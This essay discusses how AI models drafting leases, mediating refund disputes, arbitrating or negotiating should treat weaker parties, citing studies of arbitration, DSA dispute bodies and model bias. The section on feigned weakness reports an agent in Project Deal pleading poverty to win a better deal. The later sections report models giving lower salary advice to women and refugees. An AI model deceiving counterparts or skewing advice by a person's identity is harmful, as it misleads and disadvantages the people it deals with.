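An assistant that drafts contracts affects people it may never speak to. In a 2017 study of 70 residential leases from the Boston area, the legal scholar Meirav Furth-Matzkin found that 73% contained at least one term that Massachusetts law would not enforce, such as one releasing the landlord from liability for its own negligence. These terms can still harm tenants, because most of those she surveyed assumed they were enforceable. In her later experiments, tenants were about eight times as likely to bear a cost that the law puts on the landlord if the lease contained a clause shifting it to them.

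Suppose a Massachusetts landlord asks an assistant to draft a lease in which "the tenant pays for all repairs, including the heating". State law makes the landlord maintain the heating and does not let tenants waive the right to a habitable home. The assistant works for the landlord, and the tenant will see only the finished document.

Writing the clause without comment would obey the landlord but serve him badly. Under the state's regulations, putting an illegal term in a lease is itself an unfair and deceptive practice. In *Leardi v. Brown* (1985), the landlord argued that such terms had hurt nobody because he had not enforced them. The state's highest court still awarded the tenants damages, since the terms could discourage people from using their rights. A competent agent would mention this, so the duty of care to the landlord already requires a warning.

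In most cases the warning may be enough. Many landlords presumably copy clauses from an old form and reasonably want to avoid paying for what their tenants break. The assistant can offer a lawful version in which the tenant pays for damage that they or their guests cause beyond ordinary wear, and the landlord maintains the heating. This protects the tenant without taking away anything the landlord was entitled to.

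A different landlord might reply, "I know it won't stand up, but most tenants pay anyway." A clause without legal force can benefit the landlord only if the tenant believes it:

yearly value of the clause = chance of a repair × cost × extra share of tenants who pay because of the clause

Suppose one flat in five needs a $500 repair each year, and the clause raises the share of tenants who pay from 5% to 40%. The clause then saves the landlord 0.2 × $500 × 0.35 = $35 per flat a year, all of it from tenants who are wrong about the law. The landlord is asking the assistant to make a false statement of law to the tenant. If the assistant would not tell a tenant on the phone that they must pay for the boiler, it should not put the same claim in a contract.

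The assistant should therefore decline to write that clause, tell the landlord so, and draft the rest of the lease. If the landlord then adds the clause anyway, declining will have prevented little harm. But the assistant takes no further part in the deception, and the landlord loses only a service that no honest agent would have provided.

Adding "to the extent permitted by law" to the original clause is a compromise to avoid. It makes the clause true, because the law permits none of it where heating is concerned, but the tenant, who does not know the law, will read it exactly as before. Under the comment to Rule 4.1, a partly true but misleading statement like this one can count as a misrepresentation.

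The reasoning does not apply to terms that are merely tough. If the landlord wants a high rent, no pets and payment on the first of the month, the assistant should draft all three, because they are lawful and the tenant can see what they are agreeing to. A protective assistant might suggest a few days' grace for late rent, but it should leave the decision to the landlord.

Many clauses fall between these cases because nobody can be sure what a court would decide. A $400 cleaning fee might be a fair estimate of the cost or an unlawful penalty, depending on the flat and the state. Lawyers regularly draft terms they think are arguable, and an assistant that refused every doubtful one would be useless to landlords and often wrong about the law. The assistant should tell the landlord about the risk, suggest a figure that would be easier to defend, and then write what the landlord chooses. It can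 decline when it is confident that the law forbids the term. Because that depends on the state, it should ask where the flat is before drafting if the landlord has not said.

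## Should an assistant that serves both sides be neutral?

A landlord's drafting assistant works for one side, but some AI intermediaries serve both. A marketplace may use one tool to settle refund disputes between its buyers and sellers, and two neighbours may ask one assistant to set the price of a bicycle. Some of these tools mediate, helping the parties reach their own agreement, while others arbitrate, deciding the dispute for them. Most people would expect such a tool to be neutral, but neutrality can mean having no stake in the outcome, treating both sides equally in the procedure, or being indifferent to the result.

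### Equal rules for a refund dispute

A good judge is neutral in only two of these ways. She gains nothing from either side's victory and she hears both sides, but she wants the side that the law supports to win.

Imagine that a buyer pays £120 on a marketplace for a coat listed as wool, and a polyester one arrives. The seller, who edited the listing after the sale, says it read "wool style". The marketplace earns the same whoever wins, and its dispute tool gives each side 48 hours, 200 words and three attachments. The seller has been through 300 disputes and sends a copy of the edited listing, a packing photo and a paragraph that has worked before. The buyer did not save the original listing and spends most of the 200 words on how rude the seller was. The tool rejects the buyer's claim.

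The tool had no stake and applied the same rules to both sides, but the rules favoured whoever had records and practice, and only the seller had them. A tool indifferent to the result would do no more than this, but one designed to find the right answer would also check the listing's edit history, which the marketplace keeps. That check helps this buyer only because the buyer is right, and would help an honest seller just as much.

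### What experience is worth

The classic account of this advantage is *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), by the law professor Marc Galanter. It distinguishes "one-shotters", who rarely deal with the legal system and tend to have few resources, from "repeat players", who use it all the time. A repeat player such as an insurer can write its contracts with future disputes in mind, spread its legal costs over thousands of claims, and settle the cases that might set a bad precedent while fighting the others. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (1999) adds that repeat players can improve their strategy from one case to the next and get to know judges and clerks. However, *A Classic at 25*, a comment on Galanter's essay and the research it inspired, objects that nobody had yet shown repeat playing to be important in litigation.

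The figures for private arbitration are clearer. Many American employers require their staff to take disputes to an arbitrator instead of a court. *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) examined 1,213 awards from 2003 to 2007, all from cases the American Arbitration Association administered under employers' own procedures. Employees won 21.4% of them, a lower rate than studies of court trials had reported. If the arbitrator had handled a case for the same employer before, employees won 12%, according to a lawyer's summary, *Arbitration Favors Repeat Player* (2016). Average damages were $7,451 in those cases and $27,039 in the rest. *New California Data on Employment Arbitration* reports an earlier set of Colvin's figures, in which employees won 32% of cases against employers who appeared once and 13.9% against those who appeared repeatedly.

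These gaps could exist even if arbitrators don't favour their regular customers. Large employers may treat staff more carefully, settle strong claims early so that mostly weak ones reach a hearing, or do better than small employers in court too. A larger study of 2,802 awards, *Individual Employment Rights Arbitration in the United States*, also found that employers with more cases won more often and paid less.

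In securities arbitration, where investors bring complaints against their brokers, an even-handed procedure can favour the brokers. Both sides receive the same randomly generated list of possible arbitrators and can object to names on it, but most investors, unlike brokerage firms, don't know how these people have ruled before. Egan, Matvos and Seru estimate in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2018) that choosing arbitrators without either side's input would raise investors' awards by $60,000 on average.

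About 40% of that, or $24,000, comes from arbitrators competing to be chosen, which makes the whole pool more favourable to the industry. An AI assistant that looked up every arbitrator's record for an investor could not prevent this part of the loss. Egan and colleagues also find that giving both sides more choice of arbitrators would help informed investors and hurt uninformed ones.

### Whether a mediator answers for an unfair settlement

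Mediators have argued since 1981 about what to do when the parties are about to agree to something unfair. In *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, Susskind (1981) wrote that mediators in disputes over natural resources should answer for the fairness and stability of the agreements they help to reach. He thought they should consider groups not represented in the negotiations, gains that both sides have missed, and long-term effects on others.

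Joseph Stulberg disagreed in his reply, *The Theory and Practice of Mediation* (1981), arguing that a mediator without a commitment to neutrality behaves in ways that are "neither predictable nor consistent". Such a mediator would have their own aims, and the parties might reasonably stop confiding in them. Stulberg (2012) added that if mediators were not neutral, people should criticise the courts and agencies that promote or require mediation.

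Susskind's argument is strongest when a settlement affects people who never agreed to it, such as residents downstream of a factory. A single refund mainly affects the buyer and the seller, and either can refuse it. But a marketplace's tool may settle a million refunds, and the way it usually settles them then sets the terms on which everyone there trades. If it regularly suggests that buyers accept half their money back, sellers will have less reason to describe their goods accurately.

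Stulberg's worry about predictability is easier to address with software than with human mediators. A deployer can announce that its mediator will always explain the law to both sides and will not record an unlawful settlement, so neither side has to guess how it will act. His objection still applies to a tool that raises its suggested refund, without telling the parties, because the buyer seems poor.

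AI mediators already do more than pass messages between the parties. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people each played the seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o played the buyer, who said the wrong jersey had arrived, while the seller believed the buyer had misread the listing. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had no mediator. The mediators could see what each side cared about most.

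The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for human mediators. Sellers' messages became less negative after the AI intervened, but not after a human did. Talks broke down in 47% of disputes with the AI, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

One of the AI's proposals was a full refund, with the buyer paying to return the jersey. Under British consumer law, a shop that sends the wrong item must pay for its return, so a buyer who was right would give up money by accepting this deal, even though it sounds reasonable when nobody knows who is right. Hale and Gratch scored deals by how well they met each side's priorities, so their scores would not show this loss. Their experiment also did not compare strong parties with weak ones.

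### Helping both sides make their case

A mediator can partly avoid choosing between Susskind and Stulberg by making sure that both parties know their rights and can present their case. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes an AI system that prepares people before a mediation, a stage that mediators often skip. It talks to a party about the conflict and writes a report that a human mediator can check. In the coat dispute, a similar tool could ask the buyer what the listing said on the day of the purchase and explain to both sides that goods must match their description. The seller probably knows this already, so the explanation would help the buyer more.

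The tool also needs a rule for who loses when evidence is missing. Suppose that in 100 disputes like the one over the coat, the buyer is right in 60, but only half of those buyers kept a copy of the listing. If buyers have to prove what was in the listing, 30 of them wrongly lose. If sellers have to produce the original listing instead, all 60 buyers win, but honest sellers who have lost their records, say 4 of the 40, wrongly lose. Putting the burden on sellers therefore reduces wrong decisions from 30 to 4, and the tool can apply this rule without considering who is poorer.

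That figure could rise if buyers learned that they could win false claims against disorganised sellers. Someone clearing out a wardrobe may also keep no better records than the buyer. The burden should therefore fall on whoever holds the records, which here is the marketplace. Similarly, under EU consumer law, if a fault appears within a year of delivery, the seller generally has to show that it was not there at the start.

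Small-claims judges and ombudsmen both help people who have no lawyer, but in different ways. In England, the £9,000 claim for the flooded kitchen could go to either.

| | Small-claims judge | Financial Ombudsman Service |
|---|---|---|
| Who can bring the case | Either side | The customer |
| Who gathers the evidence | Mainly the parties, though the judge may question them | Largely the ombudsman's staff, who can demand the firm's records |
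| What decides it | The law | What is fair and reasonable, taking the law into account |
| Who must accept the result | Both sides, subject to appeal | The firm, if the customer accepts it |
| Who pays | The claimant pays a fee, usually recoverable from a losing defendant | Firms |

The ombudsman's procedure openly favours the customer, who can reject the decision and still go to court. But the decisions are impartial, and in most recent years the ombudsman has rejected more complaints than it upheld. This is a better model for a refund tool than equal deadlines and word limits, because it makes up for the customer's inexperience without assuming the customer is right.

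### Users who win and get nothing

The EU's Digital Services Act applies some of these ideas to social media. Article 21 lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, leave one up or suspend an account. The user picks a certified independent body to review the dispute, and the platform normally pays. The body's decisions are not binding, but platforms must take part in good faith.

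Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions by one such body in the year to March 2026. When the body could see the disputed content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. People mostly appeal when they think they have a case, so this figure does not show that platforms get most of their decisions wrong. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that users overturned about 30% of 165 million contested decisions through platforms' own appeals.

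However, the centre never saw the content in 72% of its decisions because the platform did not send it, so it ruled for the user by default. This puts the burden of proof on the side with the records, as in the coat example. But a platform that can ignore the ruling has little reason to supply the evidence. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, a German dispute body where some of them work. The content's final status matched that body's recommendation in nearly 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of those involving Meta's platforms.

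Default rulings are also weak evidence of who was right. Most concerned suspended accounts, and in the fewer than 150 suspension cases where Appeals Centre Europe saw the content, it sided with the user only 35% of the time. Platforms may have sent evidence mainly in cases they expected to win, so the true share could be higher. A marketplace could make the same default rule far more effective by paying the refund automatically when the seller or the marketplace's own staff fail to produce the listing.

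### AI judges and arbitrators

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. The association's *AI Arbitrator* page explains that the parties check the AI's summaries of their submissions. The AI then analyses the issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. The parties do not see the AI's analysis or its draft. Both must agree to use the system, which is partly why it had not produced an award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

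Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the AAA expects the tool to expand into consumer and employment cases eventually. That would be a significant change, because two building firms can freely choose an AI arbitrator, while an employee might have to accept one in the contract to get the job.

The American Arbitration Association also trained the construction version on its own past awards. An employment version trained on awards like those in Colvin's study might learn that employees usually lose, partly from cases they lost because the employer knew the arbitrator better. The human arbitrator might not notice, since each draft would look like a normal award.

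A California law enacted on 30 September 2026 forbids arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI, according to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). The AAA opposed the bill. It is unclear whether an arbitrator who edits an AI's draft has delegated part of the decision, and federal arbitration law may override a state ban.

Experiments suggest that AI judges are less likely than human judges to bend the rules for a sympathetic party. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal and varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The model responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, like law students in the same experiment. Professional judges did the opposite. The expanded *Judge AI* (2026) also finds that language models decide more like students than like judges. Such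 a model would probably enforce a harsh but lawful term against a struggling tenant as firmly as it would enforce a tenant-protection rule against a landlord, so the weaker party's protection would depend almost entirely on the rules.

Irrelevant factors, such as the order of the options, can also sway AI judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested models on choosing the better of two answers, a general task rather than a legal one. One of the stronger models, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. Having several models vote gave only limited help, because they tended to make the same mistakes. A refund tool could instead judge each dispute twice, swapping the order of the two sides' accounts, and send it to a person if the verdicts differ.

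*DRAssist* (2025) tested whether models could identify which side had the stronger case in real disputes, and the models tended to favour the complainant. In disputes over internet domain names, even the best setup recognised only 31% of those in which the other side had the stronger case. This bias would help buyers on a refund site, but in domain disputes it would often favour the more powerful party, because the complainant is usually a trademark owner and often a company challenging an individual.

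### One assistant for buyer and seller

Representing both sides is harder for an assistant than mediating between them. American lawyers may act for two clients in the same deal if both give informed written consent and the lawyer reasonably believes he or she can serve each client well. This can work for two business partners who want a fair agreement and disagree about a few details, but not for a buyer and a seller haggling over price.

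An assistant that splits the difference between the limits people report rewards the more practised bluffer. In the example of the neighbours and the bicycle, the seller would take £400 and the buyer would pay £500. If both report their limits truthfully, the assistant sets the price at £450. But a seller who has used the assistant before may claim a minimum of £480. The price then becomes £490, and the seller keeps £90 of the £100 surplus. If the buyer also exaggerates and claims a maximum of £460, the assistant finds no deal.

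The assistant could instead show both neighbours what similar bicycles have sold for and let them agree on a price, without asking how high or low either would go. If they want someone to bargain for them, each should have a separate agent that cannot see the other's instructions, as in Project Deal, where copies of the same model represented buyers and sellers. A shared assistant should say at the start that it represents neither of them.

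### When the platform pays for the tool

Payment alone doesn't determine which side a dispute body favours. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act* notes that Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded. The centre has still overturned 55% of the Facebook removals it was able to review. Users choose which Article 21 body hears their case, so these bodies may have a reason to please users. But in employment and securities arbitration, the company is the likely repeat customer, so arbitrators who want more work have a reason to please it.

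A marketplace that runs its own refund tool has more control than any of these companies. It chooses the tool, writes its instructions, can replace it and holds the records. The marketplace could favour either side. If the coat seller pays £5,000 a year in commission, the marketplace may not want to upset them over £120. But refunds keep buyers coming back, and if the seller pays for them, the marketplace may grant them generously. Someone who sells one old coat a year would have little protection against that.

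Britain's financial firms also pay for their ombudsman, but they cannot pick another one or change how it decides. A marketplace could copy part of this by having an outside body set the tool's instructions and paying a fee that does not depend on who wins. Both sides should also be able to take the dispute to a person outside the company. If the marketplace keeps full control, it should at least tell buyers and sellers that it owns the tool, and not call the tool independent.

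## How should a protective default identify the weaker party?

An assistant that favours the weaker party has to identify that party, whereas a refund tool can help both sides present their case without doing so. A status rule protects every member of a category, such as consumers, employees or policyholders. A case-by-case rule depends on the person's circumstances, including what they know, how badly they need the deal and what else they could do. Most of the protective laws described earlier rely on status, so a barrister and a school leaver both get 14 days to return a coat.

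### Where the categories go wrong

A lawyer who buys a phone is a consumer, so a rule based on status protects her even though she could read the contract in minutes. This mistake does little harm, because she can ignore the help she doesn't need, and she knows no more than any other buyer about whether the battery is faulty.

Leaving out a weaker party does more harm than protecting someone who doesn't need it. EU law defines a consumer as a person acting outside their trade or profession. A sole trader who sells candles through a large marketplace may have no lawyer and no other way to reach customers, but a rule for consumers doesn't cover her. Lawmakers can add categories, and the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service already takes complaints from small businesses. But each new category needs a limit on staff or turnover, and some firms just above the limit will be no stronger than those below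 it.

A default based on categories can also favour the stronger party. In England and Wales, the Landlord and Tenant Act 1954 gives most business tenants, whatever their size, a right to renew their lease. The law may therefore protect a supermarket chain against a retired couple who own a single shop. An assistant instructed to favour tenants would make the same mistake.

An assistant that looked at the actual parties could get all three cases right, but only if it knew the lawyer's profession, the candle seller's other income and the size of the chain. The candle seller would have to give those details to the platform's own assistant, which is risky because a company that knows someone has no alternative also knows how little they would accept.

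A consumer whose AI agent is better than the shop's is harder to classify. She may be the stronger party when haggling over a sofa, but she still can't see whether its frame is cracked. She needs the truth about the frame but no help with the price, and a rule based only on which party is weaker overall can't treat the two issues differently. The shop's assistant would also have trouble determining whose agent is better, since models from different companies performed unpredictably against each other in the supply-contract experiments.

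### How regulators define vulnerability

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers all consumers, but a court normally judges a sales practice by its likely effect on an "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A less careful buyer may get no help. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that even an average consumer can have cognitive biases. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls on lawmakers to update the definition.

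If a practice is likely to affect a vulnerable group in particular, and the trader could have foreseen this, the court considers an average member of that group instead. The directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the directive and add any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). That would probably cover someone whose husband has just died, but not someone who is merely tired and short of money before payday. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that online vulnerability depends on such situations, because companies can observe people's behaviour and infer their weaknesses.

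The proposal would also ban harmful personalised prices where the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect more personal data to find out. This spares customers questions about their health and finances, but it also means that a trader who avoids finding out faces less legal risk than one who checks. In APA-OTS's *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel* (2026), a lawyer for Germany's online retailers says it is completely unclear how a trader could know with enough certainty who is vulnerable.

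A policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026) suggests making it a breach of professional diligence for a trader to exploit a customer's digital vulnerability. A regulator could then examine what the trader did, such as charging more to people who shop at three in the morning, without first establishing which customers were vulnerable.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority uses a much broader definition. It covers any customer whose personal circumstances make them "especially susceptible to harm", particularly when a firm takes too little care (quoted in Addleshaw Goddard, *Final FCA Guidance*, 2021). The relevant characteristics include poor health, upsetting life events, low financial resilience and low capability. Credit Connect's *FCA publishes vulnerable customer guidance* (2021) reports that 27.7 million British adults, about half the total, had at least one of these characteristics,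 though not all of them would suffer harm.

The FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* mainly asks firms to monitor whether they are meeting these customers' needs and to improve where they are not. A definition that covers half the population suits that purpose, because a bank, for example, can test whether recently bereaved people understand its letters without classifying every customer. The definition is much less useful to an assistant that has to decide whom to offer more money.

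### When half the flags are wrong

Suppose that 20% of an assistant's users are at a serious disadvantage, and that a detector classifies 80% of people correctly, both among these users and among the rest. For 1,000 users, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At a serious disadvantage (200) | 160 | 40 |
| Not at a serious disadvantage (800) | 160 | 640 |

Only half of the flagged users are at a serious disadvantage. The other users are flagged at a lower rate, but there are four times as many of them, so they produce as many flags. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the detector would have to clear about 98% of the users who are not at a serious disadvantage while still finding 160 of those who are.

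Whether such a detector is good enough depends on what each error costs. A policyholder whom it misses may settle for £3,000 less than an informed one would. The cost of protecting someone needlessly ranges from a few seconds of reading to the loss of a deal they wanted. An assistant should protect a user if:

chance of disadvantage ÷ chance of no disadvantage > cost of needless protection ÷ cost of missing someone

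For flagged users the left side is 160 ÷ 160, or 1. For the rest it is 40 ÷ 640, or 1/16. The detector therefore matters only if needless protection does less harm than a missed case but more than one-sixteenth as much. If it does less than one-sixteenth as much harm, the assistant should protect everyone. If it does more harm than a missed case, the assistant should protect no one, including the people it has flagged.

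Mentioning the hotel cover barely inconveniences an informed policyholder, so the insurer's assistant should mention it to everyone. Blocking a low settlement could hurt a policyholder who has good reasons to accept it as much as it helps another, so a flag does not justify blocking one. A flag also does little to justify paying £1,500 extra, since half of those payments would go to people who could have bargained for themselves. A day's pause before signing falls between these cases. If it causes most people £20 worth of inconvenience but saves a disadvantaged person £200 on average, the ratio is 1/10, and the assistant should suggest the pause only to users it has flagged.

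### Pretending to be weak

People would also learn to trigger the detector. In Anthropic's Project Deal, one agent posed as a down-on-his-luck cowboy and pleaded poverty just because its user thought it would be funny. If such stories earned a discount, many agents would tell them, and an agent can try hundreds of versions to find one that works. Suppose half of the 800 users who are not at a serious disadvantage feign hardship successfully. The detector then flags 480 of the 800, and only a quarter of all flagged users need help. Some people in real difficulty would not know that mentioning it could get them a discount.

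If a shop demanded proof of need, such as a letter about welfare benefits, many people would rather lose £20 than explain why they are poor. It is safer to offer help that is worth little to anyone who doesn't need it, such as a plain explanation of the refund policy, because a customer gains little by pretending to be confused.

### Advice that changes with a name

A detector also needs evidence of disadvantage, and language models infer a good deal from who the user seems to be. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) asked four models what opening salary a job applicant in Denver should request. The questions covered junior and senior posts in five fields and otherwise differed only in how they described the applicant, for example as female, Hispanic or a refugee. The researchers asked each question 30 times and compared the answers for pairs of applicants,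 such as a man and a woman. The advice differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons (27.8%), whereas chance alone would usually produce about 20.

Women often got lower figures than men, and refugees mostly got lower figures than expatriates. The researchers then combined the descriptions that got the highest average figures into one persona and those that got the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. Few people would give all these details in one message, but an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may already have them. The bias was also easy to miss, because when the researchers gave models similar personas and set them exam questions, only 5 of 720 comparisons differed significantly.

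Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 80,000 queries to four models, changing only the candidate's first name and pronouns. All four recommended higher salaries for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. The models also ranked 25 things to negotiate. They tended to put remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men, although the queries contained nothing about anyone's family or preferences.

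Women may on average care more about flexible work, so the models might be predicting real preferences. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group's average to someone who has revealed nothing about herself is statistical discrimination, even if the average is accurate. It is also hard for a user to object, because she never sees what the model would have told a man with the same qualifications. The experiments don't show how many users follow the advice.

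A refugee is often the weaker party in a salary negotiation, and the models in the 2025 experiment seem to have responded to that weakness by suggesting lower salary targets. Such advice can look protective, since a modest request is less likely to annoy an employer. A developer could instead train a model to add $5,000 to every woman's target, but the model would still be treating a first name as evidence about someone's needs. A better default would start from what employers pay for the job and then ask the applicant what she wants.

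### Looking at the deal instead of the person

An assistant can often tell from the transaction itself that someone needs help. The insurer's assistant can see from the file that the kitchen is unusable, that nobody has claimed for a hotel, and that a £900 claim doesn't match a £9,000 invoice. When the traveller sells her phone, an assistant could notice that $120 is far below the $450 that competing buyers would bid, without knowing anything about the burglary. None of this requires a guess about anyone's gender or income, and telling a sad story doesn't change what is in the file. The method works less well for a one-off painting, which has no going rate.

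An assistant that is candid with everyone doesn't need to identify the weaker party, and its candour helps most the people who know least. But the timing matters. Reciting every right in every conversation would make the relevant one hard to notice, and the notice on American credit card statements changed few people's payments. Candour also does little for someone too ill or upset to use an explanation. The assistant can still offer every customer more time or a conversation with a human, so that people who need either can choose it without having to prove their need.

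### Making the informed side speak

A default also needs rules for switching it off. The law professors Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner showed why these rules matter in a 1989 article about the default terms that the law uses to fill gaps in contracts. A default that most parties would have wanted saves them the trouble of writing it down. Ayres and Gertner argued that a term one side dislikes, which they called a penalty default, can sometimes work better because that side then has to raise the subject to get rid of it.

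One of their examples concerns the deposit that a house buyer forfeits by pulling out. The seller's broker knows this can happen, but the seller may never have thought about it. If the law splits the deposit between the seller and the broker, a broker who is happy with half has no reason to mention it. If the law gives it all to the seller, a broker who wants a share has to ask for one, so the seller learns that it is negotiable.

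A protective default could work the same way. Suppose a used-car dealer's assistant mentions every fault it knows about unless the dealer tells buyers, at the start of the chat, that it won't. A dealer who switches the default off then has to warn buyers, who can pay a mechanic to inspect the car or go elsewhere. If only the dealer could see the setting, buyers would get no such warning.

Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, argues nearly the opposite, that gaps in a contract should be filled with terms that favour the party with more bargaining power. Many gaps, such as a missing price, concern only how to divide the surplus, so no term is best for the two parties jointly, and the term they would have agreed on depends on their relative bargaining power. This is a good objection to a default that gives the weaker party a larger share, because a stronger party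 can bargain its way out of it. The objection has less force against a default of disclosing a car's faults, which can determine whether the buyer wants the car at all. Ben-Shahar's rule also requires someone to work out which party is stronger, so it has the same identification problem.

### What a click can show

The right to switch off a protection should usually belong to the person it benefits. The exceptions are protections that people need to make an informed choice, since nobody can sensibly agree to be deceived about what they are agreeing to. The table applies this to the ladder of leanings, leaving out legal rights that nobody can waive.

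| Protection | Who may switch it off |
|---|---|
| True statements | Nobody |
| Correction of a known mistake | Nobody, since a person can't knowingly accept a mistake they haven't noticed |
| Information about missing rights | The weaker party, who may decline further reminders after hearing about a right once |
| Protective terms | The weaker party, after learning what the term is worth |
| A larger share of the surplus | The company, since it is the company's money |
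| Refusal of a one-sided deal | The weaker party, after learning how far the deal falls short |

A click on "I agree" is poor evidence that the weaker party has learned any of this. Suppose 30% of customers understand a waiver, and customers click at the same 90% rate whether or not they understand it. Then 30% of those who click understand the waiver, the same share as among all customers, so the click is no evidence of understanding.

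A waiver is more informative when it has a price. The insurer's assistant could offer £8,000 with the right to reopen the claim if damp appears, or £8,300 without it. Someone who gives up that right for nothing has probably not understood it, but the £300 shows the policyholder that the right is worth something, and a policyholder with a dry house may reasonably take the money.

Notice periods and formalities can also help. Business tenants in England and Wales can give up their right to renew a lease, but the landlord must first send them a prescribed warning. The tenant then signs a declaration, which must be made formally before a solicitor or similar official if the warning came less than 14 days before the tenant enters into the lease. A supermarket chain's lawyers can handle this quickly, while the process gives someone opening a first café a reason to ask what the right is worth.

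The company should also have to accept a refusal. Domínguez de Olazábal recalls how companies made cookie consent difficult to navigate, and welcomes the Commission's plan to ban repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. An assistant can politely ask the same question over and over, so a customer who has once declined to give up a protection should not have to decline again.

A shopper's own agent may click on the waiver too, just to finish the purchase. The shopper may then lose a right without seeing the question. An agent should therefore pass any waiver on to its user, with the price, and wait for an answer.

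## Who should set the protective defaults?

An agent that shows its user a waiver instead of clicking "I agree" is following a rule that somebody chose. The rule could be set by the user, the deployer, the developer, a standards or professional body, a regulator or the legislature. These parties differ in what they know about a bargain, what they stand to gain from it, and whom they answer to.

### What each candidate knows and gains

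Users know best what a deal is worth to them, and they don't have to answer to anyone else because they bear the result. But they can't switch on a protection they have never heard of. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would deal with addictive features such as autoplay mostly by requiring companies to provide an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the European Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models. Of the people who told the Commission they wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to opt in to such features.

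A user has authority only over their own interests. For example, a landlord who asks an assistant to draft a lease can't waive a protection that belongs to his tenant.

The deployer usually knows most about the transaction, since an insurer has the claim file and a marketplace has the listing's edit history. The deployer answers to its owners, to consumer law, and to its customers as far as they notice what the assistant does. It also profits when the assistant sells more. According to an opinion piece in The Capitol Forum, Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used Sparky, the company's assistant, spent about 35% more than those who did not. Keen shoppers may be more likely to use Sparky, so this doesn't show that it persuaded anyone to spend more. But a manager who proposed a protective default that lowered the figure would have to justify it.

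A developer can test a model in thousands of simulated bargains and change every copy at once, but it knows little about any particular deal, such as which party is poorer or which state's law applies. Because it sells to both sides of many bargains, it has less reason than a deployer to favour one side, although a large insurer is a more valuable customer than a single policyholder. It answers mainly to its investors and paying customers. If it chooses a bad rule, every deployer that uses the model inherits it.

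Standards and professional bodies know how people in a trade work, but they answer largely to their members. The American Bar Association drafted a duty of fairness in negotiation and then dropped it. A body that certified AI agents might also depend on fees from the companies it judged. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the June draft of an American bill, would bar the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, from recognising a certifier that gets most of its revenue from any single agent provider or large platform. A certifier that got a third of its income from each of three providers would still qualify, and its approval would create a presumption that their agents comply.

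A regulator can demand records that customers never see, earns nothing when a policyholder settles a claim for too little, and answers to the legislature and the courts. Its main weakness is that it tends to act on the problems people report. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the FTC's cases against AI companies have concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its AI lawyer. It is unclear how the FTC would treat an agent that quietly favours its provider's products.

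Only a legislature can bind every competitor and claim the voters' authority to move money from one group to another. But it is slow, and it can be influenced by organised interests such as car dealers, whose trade association has no counterpart among people who buy a car every ten years. Genasci Smith and colleagues recall that it took several years, multiple privacy scandals and action by the FTC before Apple and Google gave phone users control over the data apps could take.

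### Moving money without a vote

A developer that decides how hard its model bargains affects the division of surplus in every deal the model negotiates:

money moved = number of deals × average surplus × change in one side's share

In Liang and Xu's experiments, buyers took 91% of the surplus when both sides used Qwen3-Max, but about half when both used Gemini-3-Pro. In a hypothetical wholesale market, traders make a million deals a year with an average surplus of £20, and all their agents run on the same model. If the results carried over, replacing Gemini with Qwen would move about 1,000,000 × £20 × 0.4 = £8 million a year from sellers to buyers. Sellers could vote against a government that imposed a tax of this size on them, but they have no vote on a developer's training methods, and most would never learn why their margins had fallen.

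Presumably nobody at Alibaba or Google chose these shares. This suggests a reply to the objection, which is that having no policy on bargaining is also a choice, because the developer still releases a model that divides the surplus somehow. Genasci Smith and colleagues make a similar point about protocols, the technical standards that let agents connect to shops and to each other. Without other rules, they write, "protocol design choices become de facto governance." Anthropic, for example, released one of the most widely used protocols, the Model Context Protocol, without a built-in way to check what an agent has permission to do. Later versions added one but left it optional, so some companies omit it.

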